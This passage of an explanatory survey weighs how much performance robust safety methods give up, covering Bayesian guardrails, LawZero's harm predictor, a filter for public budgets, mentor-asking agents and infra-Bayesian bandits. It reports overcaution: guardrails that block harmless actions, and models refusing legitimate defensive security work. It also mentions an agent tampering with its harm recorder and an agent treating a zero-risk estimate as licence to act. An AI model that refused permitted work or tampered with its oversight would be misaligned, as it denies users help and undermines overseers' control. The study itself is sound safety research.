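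The guardrail can't ignore untested exceptions, because some of them are real. Suppose an agent could tamper with the system that records harm. Under one theory, the harm signal means that harm has occurred, while under another it means only that the system has recorded harm. Both theories make the same predictions while the recorder works, so data can't separate them, and with a low enough α both very probably stay in the set. If tampering is harmful under the true theory, the guardrail can then block even the first attempt. An averaging guardrail would count this danger only in proportion to that theory's posterior. It is therefore hard to stop the guardrail from blocking actions over imaginary disasters without also weakening its ability to prevent a real one that has never happened before.

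### If the truth is missing or the posterior is only approximate

The guarantee requires the true theory to be in the class. In a variation on one of the paper's examples, suppose a coin is fair and heads causes harm, but the class contains only two theories, one giving heads a 90% chance and the other a 10% chance. Each extra tail multiplies the odds in favour of the 10% theory by nine. At α = 0.0001, the 90% theory drops out of the set once there are five more tails than heads, which is certain to happen eventually with a fair coin. The guardrail then puts the risk at 10% when it is really 50%.

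A designer can guard against this by broadening the class, but must then lower α, which makes the guardrail block more actions. To choose α, the designer must also know a lower bound on the true theory's prior probability without knowing which theory is true.

The proofs also assume exact posteriors. A computer can easily update 1,024 theories about a bandit, but nobody can list every theory about the effects of a computer program or a chemical. Bengio and colleagues hope to train neural networks to approximate the posterior. They expect that finding the set of admitted theories will be much harder than approximating the posterior. They also worry that an agent could learn to exploit errors in the risk estimates.

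A broad prior can also make approximation errors worse. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) shows that a small error in approximating a mixture of all computable environments can cause a much larger error in predicting the true environment. In the worst cases, the error is multiplied by about 2ᵏ, where k is the length in bits of the true environment's shortest description. A guardrail with a margin large enough to cover such errors could block almost every action.

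A learned guardrail can also do harm by underestimating a risk. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes a language-model agent handling an appeal to restore a video. When a harm predictor returned a risk of zero, the agent treated this as confirmation that it had met all the conditions for acting and went ahead with its original plan.

### LawZero's later guardrail

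Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, a system that makes predictions but has no goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes its guardrail, which now uses a trained predictor to approximate the average over the posterior instead of searching for the most cautious theory. Before the system releases an answer, the predictor estimates the probability of harm, p, if the answer is released and if it is withheld. The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, log(p/(1 − p)), by more than a set threshold.

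LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system returns no prediction.

LawZero has gone back to averaging across theories. A single far-fetched theory can no longer block an action, so a broad prior should cause much less overcaution. But a correct theory can again be outweighed by the others. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues define safety relative to the posterior instead of the true world, and they leave open whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards.

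Their main theorem addresses a different danger, that training might produce a predictor that underestimates harm in a coordinated way across many questions. It bounds the probability of this by the product of two numbers. One is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, among those with a similar training loss. The other is the factor by which training can increase that share. They argue that both should be small, but the paper has no experiments, and they acknowledge that neither number can be calculated directly in practice.

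Some sources of overcaution remain. The threshold has to allow for errors in the predictor, just as a robot's safety limit needs a margin for errors in its simulator.

Measuring harm in log-odds can add to the problem. A threshold of log 2 blocks any answer that more than doubles the odds of harm, whether the risk rises from 10% to 19% or from one in a million to three in a million. The paper limits this effect by treating all probabilities below a small ε as equal to ε, so ε determines how many nearly harmless answers the guardrail blocks.

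A per-answer threshold also doesn't limit the total risk, as was true for the bandit. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues point out that many individually acceptable answers could add up to a larger effect. They suggest dividing a fixed risk budget among the answers, which leaves less risk for each one as the number of answers grows.

### How often guardrails block harmless actions

None of the papers on LawZero's research page in November 2026 measured how often its guardrail would block a harmless action. Patriquin's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (2026) reports that LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026 and that its immediate goal was a guardrail that could be attached to existing models. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

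Other researchers have measured the errors of simpler guardrails, which classify requests or actions without giving a Bayesian bound. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) tested several of them on instructions to robots, some of which implied harm without stating it. The researchers set each guard's threshold by how many of 71 harmless instructions it flagged:

| Harmless instructions flagged | Runs with implied harm that the guards missed |
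|---|---|
| 1 or 2 of 71 (1.4–2.8%) | 50–90% |
| 7 of 71 (9.9%) | 13–62% |

At the stricter setting, the guards also flagged up to 13 of 51 harmless control instructions. They make these errors because they can't tell harmful instructions from harmless ones well enough, so a better guard could reduce both missed harmful instructions and false alarms. But a worst-case bound would stay cautious even with a perfectly calculated posterior, because the data can't rule out some theories.

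*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) compared defences for language-model agents on AgentHarm, a benchmark with both harmful and harmless tasks. Without a defence, the agents rarely refused harmless tasks. Every defence substantially increased these refusals. Much of the drop in performance came from the refusals rather than from failures on tasks the agents attempted.

When a guardrail wrongly rejects an action, the performance lost depends on what the agent can do next. In *OSGuard* (2026), a guardrail for computer-use agents returns its reason for blocking an action, and the agent proposes another from the same state. If a harmless alternative works as well, the mistake may add only one step. In the bandit, by contrast, rejecting every arm ended the episode.

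*CIVeX* (2026) applies the veto rule to language-model agents. Its verifier holds several candidate causal graphs, which are diagrams of what affects what, and lets the agent act only if the action passes a statistical test under every graph. If the true graph is among them, the chance of a harmful action stays below a chosen limit, which, unlike α in the Bayesian guardrail, doesn't have to shrink as graphs are added. But each added graph can still block useful actions.

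Refusing can also be harmful. Scale Labs collected conversations in which people defending computer systems asked language models for help with legitimate work. The models refused outright in 12.2% of the conversations. The rate was 34.3% for malware analysis and 43.8% for system hardening (closing off weaknesses before an attacker can use them). LawZero's rule assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice, and Bengio, Richardson and colleagues say that situations where it isn't need a separate analysis.

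## A filter that can refuse every action, and an agent that can ask a mentor

If a guardrail rejects every action, the system stops, and the performance lost depends on what happens while the system isn't acting. In *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024) describe a safety filter that can reject every action. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) describe an agent that hands control to a trusted mentor instead of stopping.

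### A filter for public decisions

Berdoz and Wattenhofer imagine an AI system that sets tax rates and public spending. They treat society as an MDP in which the reward at each step is an aggregate, such as the average, of citizens' satisfaction with the new state. A sample of citizens rates the states that the world model predicts.

A planner could come close to the highest achievable welfare, but only with an extraordinarily accurate world model. If satisfaction runs from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, total discounted welfare can reach 100. Guaranteeing a result within 10 points of the best achievable would then require the relative entropy between the real and predicted next-state distributions to stay below about 10⁻¹¹ for every state and action.

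They therefore turn to the weaker goal of stopping a policy from doing lasting damage, even if nobody can inspect how it works. An action is safe if the best possible policy could still achieve an expected welfare of at least ω afterwards. A policy is safe if every action it might take passes this test with probability at least 1 − δ. Because the test uses expected welfare, it allows some gambles. If ω = 4, an action that leads with equal probability to a ruined society worth 0 or a thriving one worth 9 counts as safe, since the average is 4.5.

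The filter simulates the future to estimate each action's total value Q, and allows the action only if

Q ≥ γω + U_max + α.

- γω is the required future welfare, discounted by one step.
- U_max is the highest satisfaction possible in one step. Q includes the satisfaction that the action brings immediately, which says nothing about the future, so the filter subtracts the most that this could be.
- α is a margin for errors in Q.

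The margin has three parts. The first is 2ΔU·d′/(1−γ)², where ΔU is the range of satisfaction and d′ is an upper bound on the world model's total-variation error at the state and action where the model is least accurate. The second covers sampling error, since the filter queries only some citizens and simulates only some futures. The third, γᴴΔU/(1−γ), covers everything after the H simulated steps.

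More polling and computing can shrink the second and third parts, but the computing quickly becomes impossible. At γ = 0.99, reducing the third part to 1 point takes 458 steps of look-ahead. Even with three possible actions and one simulated outcome for each, the simulation would have more than 10²⁰⁰ branches. The first part shrinks only if somebody improves the world model.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer warn that an inaccurate world model will drastically reduce the number of verifiably safe actions, until the policy refuses to act at all. Their formula implies that a small inaccuracy is enough. No action can be worth more than 100 at γ = 0.99, so with ω = 50 the filter must refuse everything once α exceeds 49.5. The first part of the margin reaches that level when d′ is about 0.25%. A tighter version of one inequality in their proof would halve this part and raise the limit to about 0.5%. They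 note that nobody can measure the model's accuracy exactly without knowing the true model, and they suggest using a conservative estimate, which would widen the margin further.

### Three budgets

Suppose the system must choose one of three budgets, with γ = 0.9 and ω = 4. Total welfare can now reach 10, and the threshold without a margin is 0.9 × 4 + 1 = 4.6. Repeating last year's budget gives an immediate satisfaction of 0.5 and a future worth 5, so Q = 0.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.0. A small change gives 0.6 and a future worth 7, so Q = 6.9. A major reform gives 0.9 and a future worth 9, so Q = 9.0. The table ignores sampling and look-ahead errors.

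| World-model error d′ | Margin α | Threshold | Budgets allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 4.6 | all three |
| 0.5% | 1 | 5.6 | small change, reform |
| 1.5% | 3 | 7.6 | reform |
| 2.5% | 5 | 9.6 | none |

The filter refuses last year's budget first, even though the model's predictions are probably most accurate for it. This is because the filter gives every action the same margin, based on the model's largest error anywhere. SPiDR's penalty is larger where simulators disagree, so it would probably be larger for the reform than for last year's budget.

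The filter rejects some safe actions even when the model is perfect. For example, an unpopular budget with an immediate satisfaction of 0.1 and a future worth 4.5 meets the definition of safety, but its Q is only 4.15. The filter rejects it because it subtracts a full point for immediate satisfaction, although the budget contributed only 0.1.

If the unfiltered policy would choose the reform, the price of robustness is zero until d′ reaches 2.2%. Beyond that, the system stops, and the price depends on what replaces its decision. If last year's budget automatically stays in force, the price is 9.0 − 5.0 = 4.0. If public spending ceases and leaves society with a value of 1, it is 8.0. Berdoz and Wattenhofer point out that society is very probably not yet in a destructive state when the filter stops the system. But it may enter one later if nobody governs it.

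### Planning for the worst and asking for help

Like the Bayesian guardrail, Cohen and Hutter's agent keeps a posterior over world models. At each step, it selects models from most to least probable until their combined posterior exceeds β. With posteriors of 50%, 30%, 15%, 4% and 1%, it keeps three models at β = 0.9 and four at β = 0.98. It then applies maximin to these models, with values on a scale from 0 to 1.

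On its own, this pessimism would discourage the agent from trying anything new, so the agent can let a mentor choose the next action. The mentor may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. To decide whether to ask, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor's behaviour at random from its posteriors, then calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, the mentor takes over for that step. For example, if the mentor's value is 0.8, the agent's is 0.5, and the random amount is drawn uniformly from 0 to 2, the agent has a 15% chance of asking. The agent always asks the mentor when every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

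Cohen and Hutter prove that any amount by which the agent's policy does worse than the mentor's shrinks to zero over time, as does the probability that the agent asks the mentor. Roughly, as long as the mentor's policy looks better, the agent keeps asking and seeing the results. The value estimates for that policy from the models in the agent's set then converge, and the agent chooses a plan that is at least as good.

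These results have no deadline. Cohen and Hutter note that regret bounds are impossible in general environments because of traps, which are mistakes that no later action can repair. They also compare the agent with the mentor from the agent's current situation, so an agent that had already fallen into a trap would pass if the mentor could do no better from there.

### Events that have never happened

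The traps are the reason for the paper's other main result. Let E be an event that has never happened, such as a catastrophe the designers never thought of. Consider a world model that matches the true world until E happens and then predicts a reward of zero forever. As with the Bayesian guardrail's untested exceptions, data can't distinguish this model from the true one before E happens, and neither model's posterior is likely to fall far. If β is close enough to 1, the pessimistic model therefore stays in the set. Any plan that immediately causes E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or asks the mentor.

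The probability that the agent ever causes E before the mentor does is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the prior on the pessimistic model. If the mentor would never cause E, E very probably never happens. Nobody has to define the catastrophe in advance or recognize it when it happens. Cohen and Hutter see this as an advantage over having a person veto dangerous actions, because a person might not recognize a complicated sequence of actions that leads to disaster, but would be unlikely to carry it out by accident.

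The guarantee requires a very high β. A trial period in which the mentor makes every decision can raise the true world's weight, but it doesn't change the ratio between the two models' weights. Suppose the trial brings the true world's weight close to 1, and E takes 20 bits to describe, with each bit halving a model's weight. The ratio is then about one in a million, and 99% confidence requires 1 − β to be about 10⁻⁸.

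At that level, the agent also avoids harmless and beneficial events that have never happened. The Bayesian guardrail had this problem too, but here the mentor can cause such an event first. If the mentor causes E and rewards continue, the data refute the pessimistic model, which then no longer deters the agent from causing E. The mentor therefore limits the performance lost to robustness partly by supplying evidence the agent is too cautious to collect.

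The agent can also outperform its mentor. In one example, the mentor uses a fair coin toss to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and another with a reward of ½. The agent takes the better action more than half the time in the long run, whatever the value of β. For realistic tasks, Cohen and Hutter offer only an informal argument. They expect a 99% pessimistic agent to exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be real, and they believe people often miss such patterns. But the safety guarantee in the earlier example required far more than 99% pessimism, and such an agent might exploit far fewer patterns.

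The proofs assume that the agent's sets include the true world and the mentor's actual policy, and that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum. The set of world models must also include the pessimistic version for each event of concern. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the agent is tractable only with very simple sets of models. Their planning algorithm enumerates every possible history up to its horizon, which is again 458 steps at γ = 0.99 and an accuracy of 1%.

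### Later agents with mentors

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* simplifies the design by replacing the worst case with an average that includes an extreme loss. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes a reward of −L is possible. It hands control to a mentor when its expected value falls to −1 or below. With L = 999, this happens once the agent sees at least a 0.2% chance of receiving −L forever, even if it is otherwise sure of the maximum reward. The agent also occasionally follows a randomly chosen mentor to learn what the mentors can do.

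Unlike the 2020 agent, this one has a proven learning rate. Once T is large enough, it falls noticeably short of its best mentor on at most about T^(2/3) of the first T steps. But protecting against more complicated events slows the guaranteed learning. To ensure that the agent never causes a 20-bit event before a mentor does, L must be at least about a million times an unknown constant. The paper's bound on the total shortfall grows with L², so at that L the bound is uninformative for the first 10³⁸ steps. The agent may learn much faster in practice, but there are no experiments yet, and the ideal version is not computable.

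A learned imitation of the mentor would be cheaper than a person on call. Developers often train language models to earn reward while penalizing them for departing from a base model that imitates people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this penalty may fail in new situations. A good imitator without relevant data can't rule out much, so it gives some probability to actions that people would never take. If it gives such an action a probability of 1 in 1,000, the penalty for taking it is only about 10 bits. After a simple unprecedented event, a policy can therefore earn nearly the maximum reward, by whatever means, while incurring only a small total penalty. More training data hardly improves this protection. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain what the person would do, but computing it exactly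 is also intractable.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) account for traps by comparing two separate runs from the same starting point, one by the agent and one by the mentor. An agent that ruins its prospects early therefore does worse than a mentor who doesn't. Their agent asks for help when its situation is too far from any in which the mentor has recommended the action it is considering. They prove that the agent's average shortfall per step relative to the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks for help both go to zero, even when some mistakes are irreversible.

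This requires a reliable measure of how similar two situations are, and an action that is safe in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar ones. The number of requests also grows almost as fast as the number of steps when situations have many features. With n features, the number of requests over T steps is proportional to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, an agent with one feature would ask the mentor on about 3% of a million steps, and an agent with ten would ask on about half of them. The agent with ten features would need 10⁴⁴ steps to bring its requests down to 1% of steps. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with recorded data could reduce the number of requests.

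### Refusing compared with asking

*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies an agent that has no mentor but can abstain when an input looks unfamiliar. If inputs come from one fixed distribution, the agent's average regret goes to zero. If every input is far from anything familiar, the agent cannot safely learn where acting would help, and low regret is impossible. Even where abstaining is harmless, an agent that only abstains may never become able to do useful work.

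An agent that can ask a mentor can fall back on what the mentor would do instead of doing nothing. In the budget example, suppose parliament is the mentor and would choose the small change, worth 6.9. A system that does at least as well as parliament loses at most 2.1 relative to the reform. If the filter stops the system instead, the loss is 4.0 if last year's budget continues, or 8.0 if spending ceases.

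The mentor must be available in time, which is easier when setting a budget than when driving. The mentor must also be safe in situations created by earlier decisions of the agent and other mentors, a concern that *Golden Handcuffs* raises. For example, a surgeon may have to take over halfway through an operation that they would never have begun that way.

The guarantee of 6.9 stays the same whether the best achievable budget is worth 7 or 10, so the possible loss grows with the system's abilities. *Golden Handcuffs* acknowledges that the safety rule can prevent the agent from reaching outcomes that require superhuman performance beyond the mentors' abilities. More capable mentors could help if somebody could verify that they were safe. Plaut and colleagues describe a 2019 result by Kosoy in which the agent approaches the best possible reward even with a suboptimal mentor. But the result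 assumes a finite number of states and hypotheses, and a mentor who takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. A human mentor might never take the best action if only a superhuman system could see its value.

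## An agent that plans for the worst of a set of worlds

The guarantees for the Bayesian guardrail and for Cohen and Hutter's agent hold only if one of the theories they consider is true. That is a strong assumption, because the real world is more complicated than any theory an agent could compute with, and it contains other agents that may be trying to predict what the agent will do. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020, uses partial theories instead. A partial theory describes some features of the world and leaves the rest open, so it can be true even if every complete theory on the agent's list is false.

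### Averaging some uncertainties and not others

In an interview with Filan (2021), Kosoy gave the example of a world that produces an endless string of zeros and ones, and a hypothesis that every second digit is zero. The hypothesis leaves the other digits unspecified, and they may follow a pattern too complex for the agent to compute. An ordinary Bayesian must still assign probabilities to those digits, and can only choose among patterns simple enough to compute. An infra-Bayesian represents the hypothesis as the credal set of all distributions in which every second digit is zero.

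Such an agent handles two kinds of uncertainty differently. It gives each hypothesis i a prior probability wᵢ and averages over the hypotheses, as a Bayesian would. Within the credal set Kᵢ of a hypothesis, where it has no defensible basis for assigning probabilities, it assumes the worst. This second kind is Knightian uncertainty. The agent picks the policy π with the highest value of

Σ wᵢ × (the lowest J(π; P) for any P in Kᵢ).

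If every credal set contains a single distribution, this is ordinary Bayesian averaging. If there is only one hypothesis, it is maximin.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates Knightian uncertainty with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. People usually value a bet that pays $100 for drawing red less on the second urn than on the first, and the same is true for black. No single prior explains this, because the chances of red and black add up to 1, so the two bets on the second urn should together be worth $100. A person whose credal set puts the chance of red anywhere between 40% and 60% values each bet at $40, its worst case. If the mixture is even, this person gives up an expected gain of $5 by refusing to buy a bet for $45.

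### Keeping to a plan after new evidence

Maximin agents have trouble sticking to their plans. Lim and Park (2026) note in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* that rules for guarding against several priors are generally not dynamically consistent. After seeing the data, a decision-maker may no longer want to do what the rule prescribed in advance.

Suppose a farmer has one model of a dry season and one of a wet season. In both models, a storm warning comes with probability one half, and the farmer chooses a crop only if the warning comes.

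| Situation | Income in the dry model | Income in the wet model |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0 | 10 |
| Warning, farmer plants millet | 4 | 0 |
| Warning, farmer plants rice | 1 | 3 |

Before the season, a plan to plant millet after a warning is worth 2 on average in the dry model and 5 in the wet one. A plan to plant rice instead is worth 0.5 and 6.5, so millet has the better worst case. If the farmer looks only at what can still happen once the warning comes, the worst case is 0 for millet and 1 for rice. The farmer therefore switches to rice, although the warning was equally likely in both models.

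The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by attaching two numbers to each model. A scale λ records how probable the model made the observations so far, and an offset b records the average reward from the branches that did not happen. The agent values a plan at λ times its expected reward from here on, plus b. After the warning, λ is one half in both models, while b is 0 in the dry model and 5 in the wet one. Millet is again worth 2 and 5, and rice 0.5 and 6.5, so the farmer plants millet as planned. (The full rule also rescales the values, which doesn't change their order.)

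The guarantee of 2 was an average over the possibilities of a warning and no warning. A farmer who has just seen the warning might object that income from a season without one doesn't help now, but a farmer who expects to switch crops after a warning can guarantee only 0.5.

### The trap bandit

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small working agent of this kind. Without any Knightian uncertainty, it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent in four test problems.

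Aryal and colleagues then tested the infra-Bayesian agent on a slot machine with two arms. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, the agent has nothing else to learn. In a risky world, the better-paying arm is also a trap that occasionally gives a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which arm paid better, but treated whether the world was safe or risky as Knightian uncertainty. They compared it with Bayesian agents that assigned a prior probability to the trap as well. The greedy Bayesian agent always pulls the arm with the highest expected reward.

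| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior chance of a trap | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

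Regret here depends on which arm the agent pulls, not on luck, so an agent that pulls the trapped arm and escapes still incurs regret.

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about 100 times that of the Bayesian. Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a world at random from its posterior and acts as if that world were true, hardly helped the Bayesian with the wrong prior, whose median regret was still 595.2.

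Even the cautious agent had a catastrophe in 4% of runs in the mostly risky setting. Its planning allowed for the possibility that the arm with the higher reward was a trap, but it had to pull the arms to find out which one had the higher reward, and it could neither abstain nor ask a mentor.

### When caution pays

Aryal and colleagues don't state how many pulls each agent made or how often the trap went off, but their results fit 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull of the trapped arm. The trapped arm would then be worth 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 per pull, 9.6 less than the other arm's 0.3. An agent that pulled it 100 times would have a regret of 960, the highest figure in the table. In a safe world, 100 pulls of the worse arm give a regret of 40, which also matches. The chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 pulls is 63%, close to the observed 65%.

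The medians describe typical runs. A regret of 9.6 equals one pull of the trapped arm, 39.6 equals 99 pulls of the worse arm in a safe world, and 609.6 equals between 63 and 64 pulls of the trapped arm. At a 1% risk per pull, the chance of a catastrophe reaches 50% after about 69 pulls, so the Bayesian with the wrong prior probably kept pulling the trapped arm until it observed a catastrophe.

The paper does not calculate when caution is worthwhile, but a break-even point follows from the same numbers. Once the agent knows which arm pays better, avoiding that arm costs 0.4 per step in a safe world and saves 9.6 per step in a risky one. If q is the chance that the world is risky, caution pays on average when

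9.6q > 0.4(1 − q), or q > 4%.

With the safe world as the nominal model, the price of robustness is 0.4 out of 0.7, or 57% of the reward. It works like an insurance premium, and at q = 1% it is a bad buy. The agent gives up about 0.40 per step on average to save about 0.10. (The comparison shifts a little if the alternative is an agent that switches arms after its first catastrophe. Over 100 steps, caution beats that agent only when q is above about 6%.)

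A Bayesian can fairly object that maximin makes no use of this threshold. The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the higher-reward arm whether the chance of a trap is 99% or one in a million. It is also insensitive to how bad the trap is. If the trap went off on only 0.05% of pulls, avoiding it would save just 0.1 per step in a risky world, and caution would be worthwhile only if q were above 80%, but the maximin agent would still avoid the arm.

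The experiment supports the usual reply, that nobody can trust the prior, less strongly than the gap between 9.6 and 609.6 suggests. The losing agent's prior made traps 99 times rarer than safe worlds, when the reverse was true. A Bayesian agent that gave traps a prior probability of 5% would also have been very wrong, but it would have avoided the trapped arm once it had identified it, because the prior only has to be on the correct side of 4%.

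The reply gets stronger as the possible harm grows. If the catastrophe caused a loss of 100,000 instead of 1,000, the threshold would fall to 0.04%. Distinguishing a 0.01% chance from a 0.1% chance is much harder than distinguishing 1% from 99%, especially for an event that has never happened.

An infra-Bayesian agent can also use the threshold if its credal set is narrower. If a designer could defend a range of 1% to 3% for the chance of a trap and gave the agent that range, the agent would plan for 3% and pull the higher-reward arm. Aryal and colleagues' agent never knowingly pulled that arm because its set ran from 0% to 100%. That wide range caused most of its performance loss in mostly safe worlds.

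### Minimizing the largest regret

Minimax regret, which keeps the largest regret as small as possible, also needs no prior. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out that people sometimes confuse it with maximin, although the two rules agree only in special cases.

Suppose the agent knows which arm of the trap bandit pays better and pulls it with probability x. Its regret per step is 0.4(1 − x) in a safe world and 9.6x in a risky one. The agent minimizes its worst-case regret by making these equal, at x = 4%. Its regret is then 0.384 per step in either world, compared with a worst case of 0.4 for an agent that never pulls the arm.

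This rule does respond to the stakes. If the trap went off on only 0.05% of pulls, the agent would pull the better-paying arm 80% of the time. The rule also makes better use of data of unknown quality, which is why Che, Li and Luo (2026), in *Learning Against Nature*, prefer it to maximin. For example, a decision-maker might face a yes-or-no question with even odds and have one report whose reliability could be anything from 50% to 100%. Under maximin, the decision-maker assumes the report is worthless and ignores it. Under minimax regret with squared errors, the decision-maker puts 75% on the reported answer, halfway between the 50% that a useless report would justify and the 100% that a perfect one would.

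Caution still slows learning under minimax regret. Che and colleagues show that as the number of reports n grows, the error of a learner who knows the reports' quality shrinks exponentially in n, while the robust learner's error shrinks exponentially only in √n. They call this gap the asymptotic price of robustness. If the constants were equal, the robust learner would need 10,000 reports to match the other learner's accuracy with 100.

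If the harm is irreversible, though, pulling the trapped arm 4% of the time is unacceptable. In a risky world, the probability of a catastrophe would be about 4% over 100 steps and 98% over 10,000. The calculation treats a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000 that enough small gains can offset, and it assumes that the agent carries on afterwards. Entering a larger loss only makes the agent pull the arm proportionally less often, so the expected loss from catastrophes in a risky world stays at 0.4 per step however severe they are. To exclude such gambles, a designer needs a separate limit on the probability of a catastrophe, like the driver's 2% rule.

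Neither rule avoids priors entirely. Lim and Park explain that, when the game against Nature has an equilibrium, a maximin or minimax-regret choice is also the best choice for a Bayesian with a particular prior, called the least favourable prior. In the trap bandit, the minimax-regret agent acts like a Bayesian who puts the chance of a trap at exactly 4%, where both arms look equally good, while the maximin agent acts like one who puts it at 4% or more. Lim and Park suggest asking whether it is reasonable to act as if the least favourable prior were right.

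The least favourable prior depends on the decision, so a Bayesian could not generally replace maximin with a fixed prior of 5%. The matching prior would start at 0.04% with a catastrophe of 100,000 and at 80% with a mild trap. No single prior reproduces maximin's caution across decisions without adding unnecessary caution to some of them.

### An agent that ignores good luck

The second bandit in the paper by Aryal and colleagues has no catastrophes. The first arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown, possibly hostile mechanism resets both probabilities at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, because its lowest possible chance of a reward is 0.4, compared with 0.3 for the first.

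It keeps pulling the second arm even if the first gives higher rewards for thousands of steps. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct, since an adversary could make the first arm look attractive and then lower its reward as soon as the agent switched. Always pulling the second arm yields at most 0.3 less per step than pulling the first, while always pulling the first could yield 0.5 less than pulling the second. The Bayesian agents used for comparison had priors concentrated on a single corner of the allowed ranges. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm, so the experiment shows how much a Bayesian agent's choice depends on its prior, not that maximin is better in general.

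Minimax regret does well here. An agent that pulls the second arm 62.5% of the time has a largest regret of about 0.19 per step, well below 0.3. Its guaranteed reward falls only slightly, from 0.4 to 0.3625.

Over a long run, an agent can do better still. Kosoy's thesis describes algorithms for adversarial bandits, in which an opponent may choose the rewards at each step based on everything that has happened so far. With N steps and a finite number of arms, these algorithms fall short of the best single arm by a total proportional to √(number of arms × N). If the first arm gave 0.7 and the second 0.4 for 10,000 steps, the infra-Bayesian agent would earn about 4,000, while an adversarial-bandit algorithm would earn 7,000 minus a small multiple of √(2 × 10,000), or about 141. If the first arm's rewards then dropped, the algorithm would still average nearly 0.4 in the long run, because the second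 arm never gives less. An agent therefore needs to ignore good luck only if it must have the 0.4 guarantee at every step.

### Learning what to guard against

The shortfall of adversarial-bandit algorithms grows with the number of arms, so they become useless when there are very many. Extending them to infinitely many arms requires the reward to depend on the choice of arm in a regular way, such as linearly. Kosoy's example is a city that sets its traffic lights each day. Residents make a steady total number of trips to the beach and the cinema, but the split between the two is unpredictable and may change abruptly when the light settings change. An infra-Bayesian learner can estimate the total from data and guard against the worst split.

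To prove that such learners succeed, Kosoy accepts a weaker benchmark than the best fixed choice in hindsight. The benchmark is the most that an agent could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis but not what Nature would do within it:

V* = the highest value, over all choices x, of the lowest expected reward that the true hypothesis allows for x.

Regret over T rounds is T × V* minus the expected total reward. In the bandit with two ranges, V* is 0.4, so an agent that always pulls the second arm has zero regret, even when the first arm yields 0.7. Regret against V* therefore doesn't measure how much reward the agent gives up when the world is better than its worst case.

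The weaker maximin benchmark is hard to avoid in sequential problems. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) cite a family of robust MDPs in which regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the horizon. Against the maximin benchmark, they prove a regret bound of about H√(S³AT) for T episodes of H steps each, with S states and A actions. If the reward per step is at most 1, a problem with ten states and four actions would need about 40 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, before the bound guaranteed an average shortfall per episode below 1% of the maximum reward. Their algorithm is also not computationally efficient.

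In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) found a special case solvable in polynomial time. In this case, each hypothesis constrains the average outcome of every choice through linear equations, and the choices and outcomes each fill a ball. The learner's regret grows as √T, the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors. They also proved that several small generalizations are NP-hard.

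A simpler version of their learner starts with a narrow guess about which average outcomes Nature can produce for each choice. It picks the choice whose worst outcome within the guess is best, repeats it for a block of rounds and averages the results to reduce noise. If the average falls outside the guess, the learner widens the guess to include it. Like the full learner, this version is pessimistic about outcomes it already considers possible and optimistic about everything else. Its regret grows as T^(2/3), which over a million rounds is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for the faster method, again ignoring constants.

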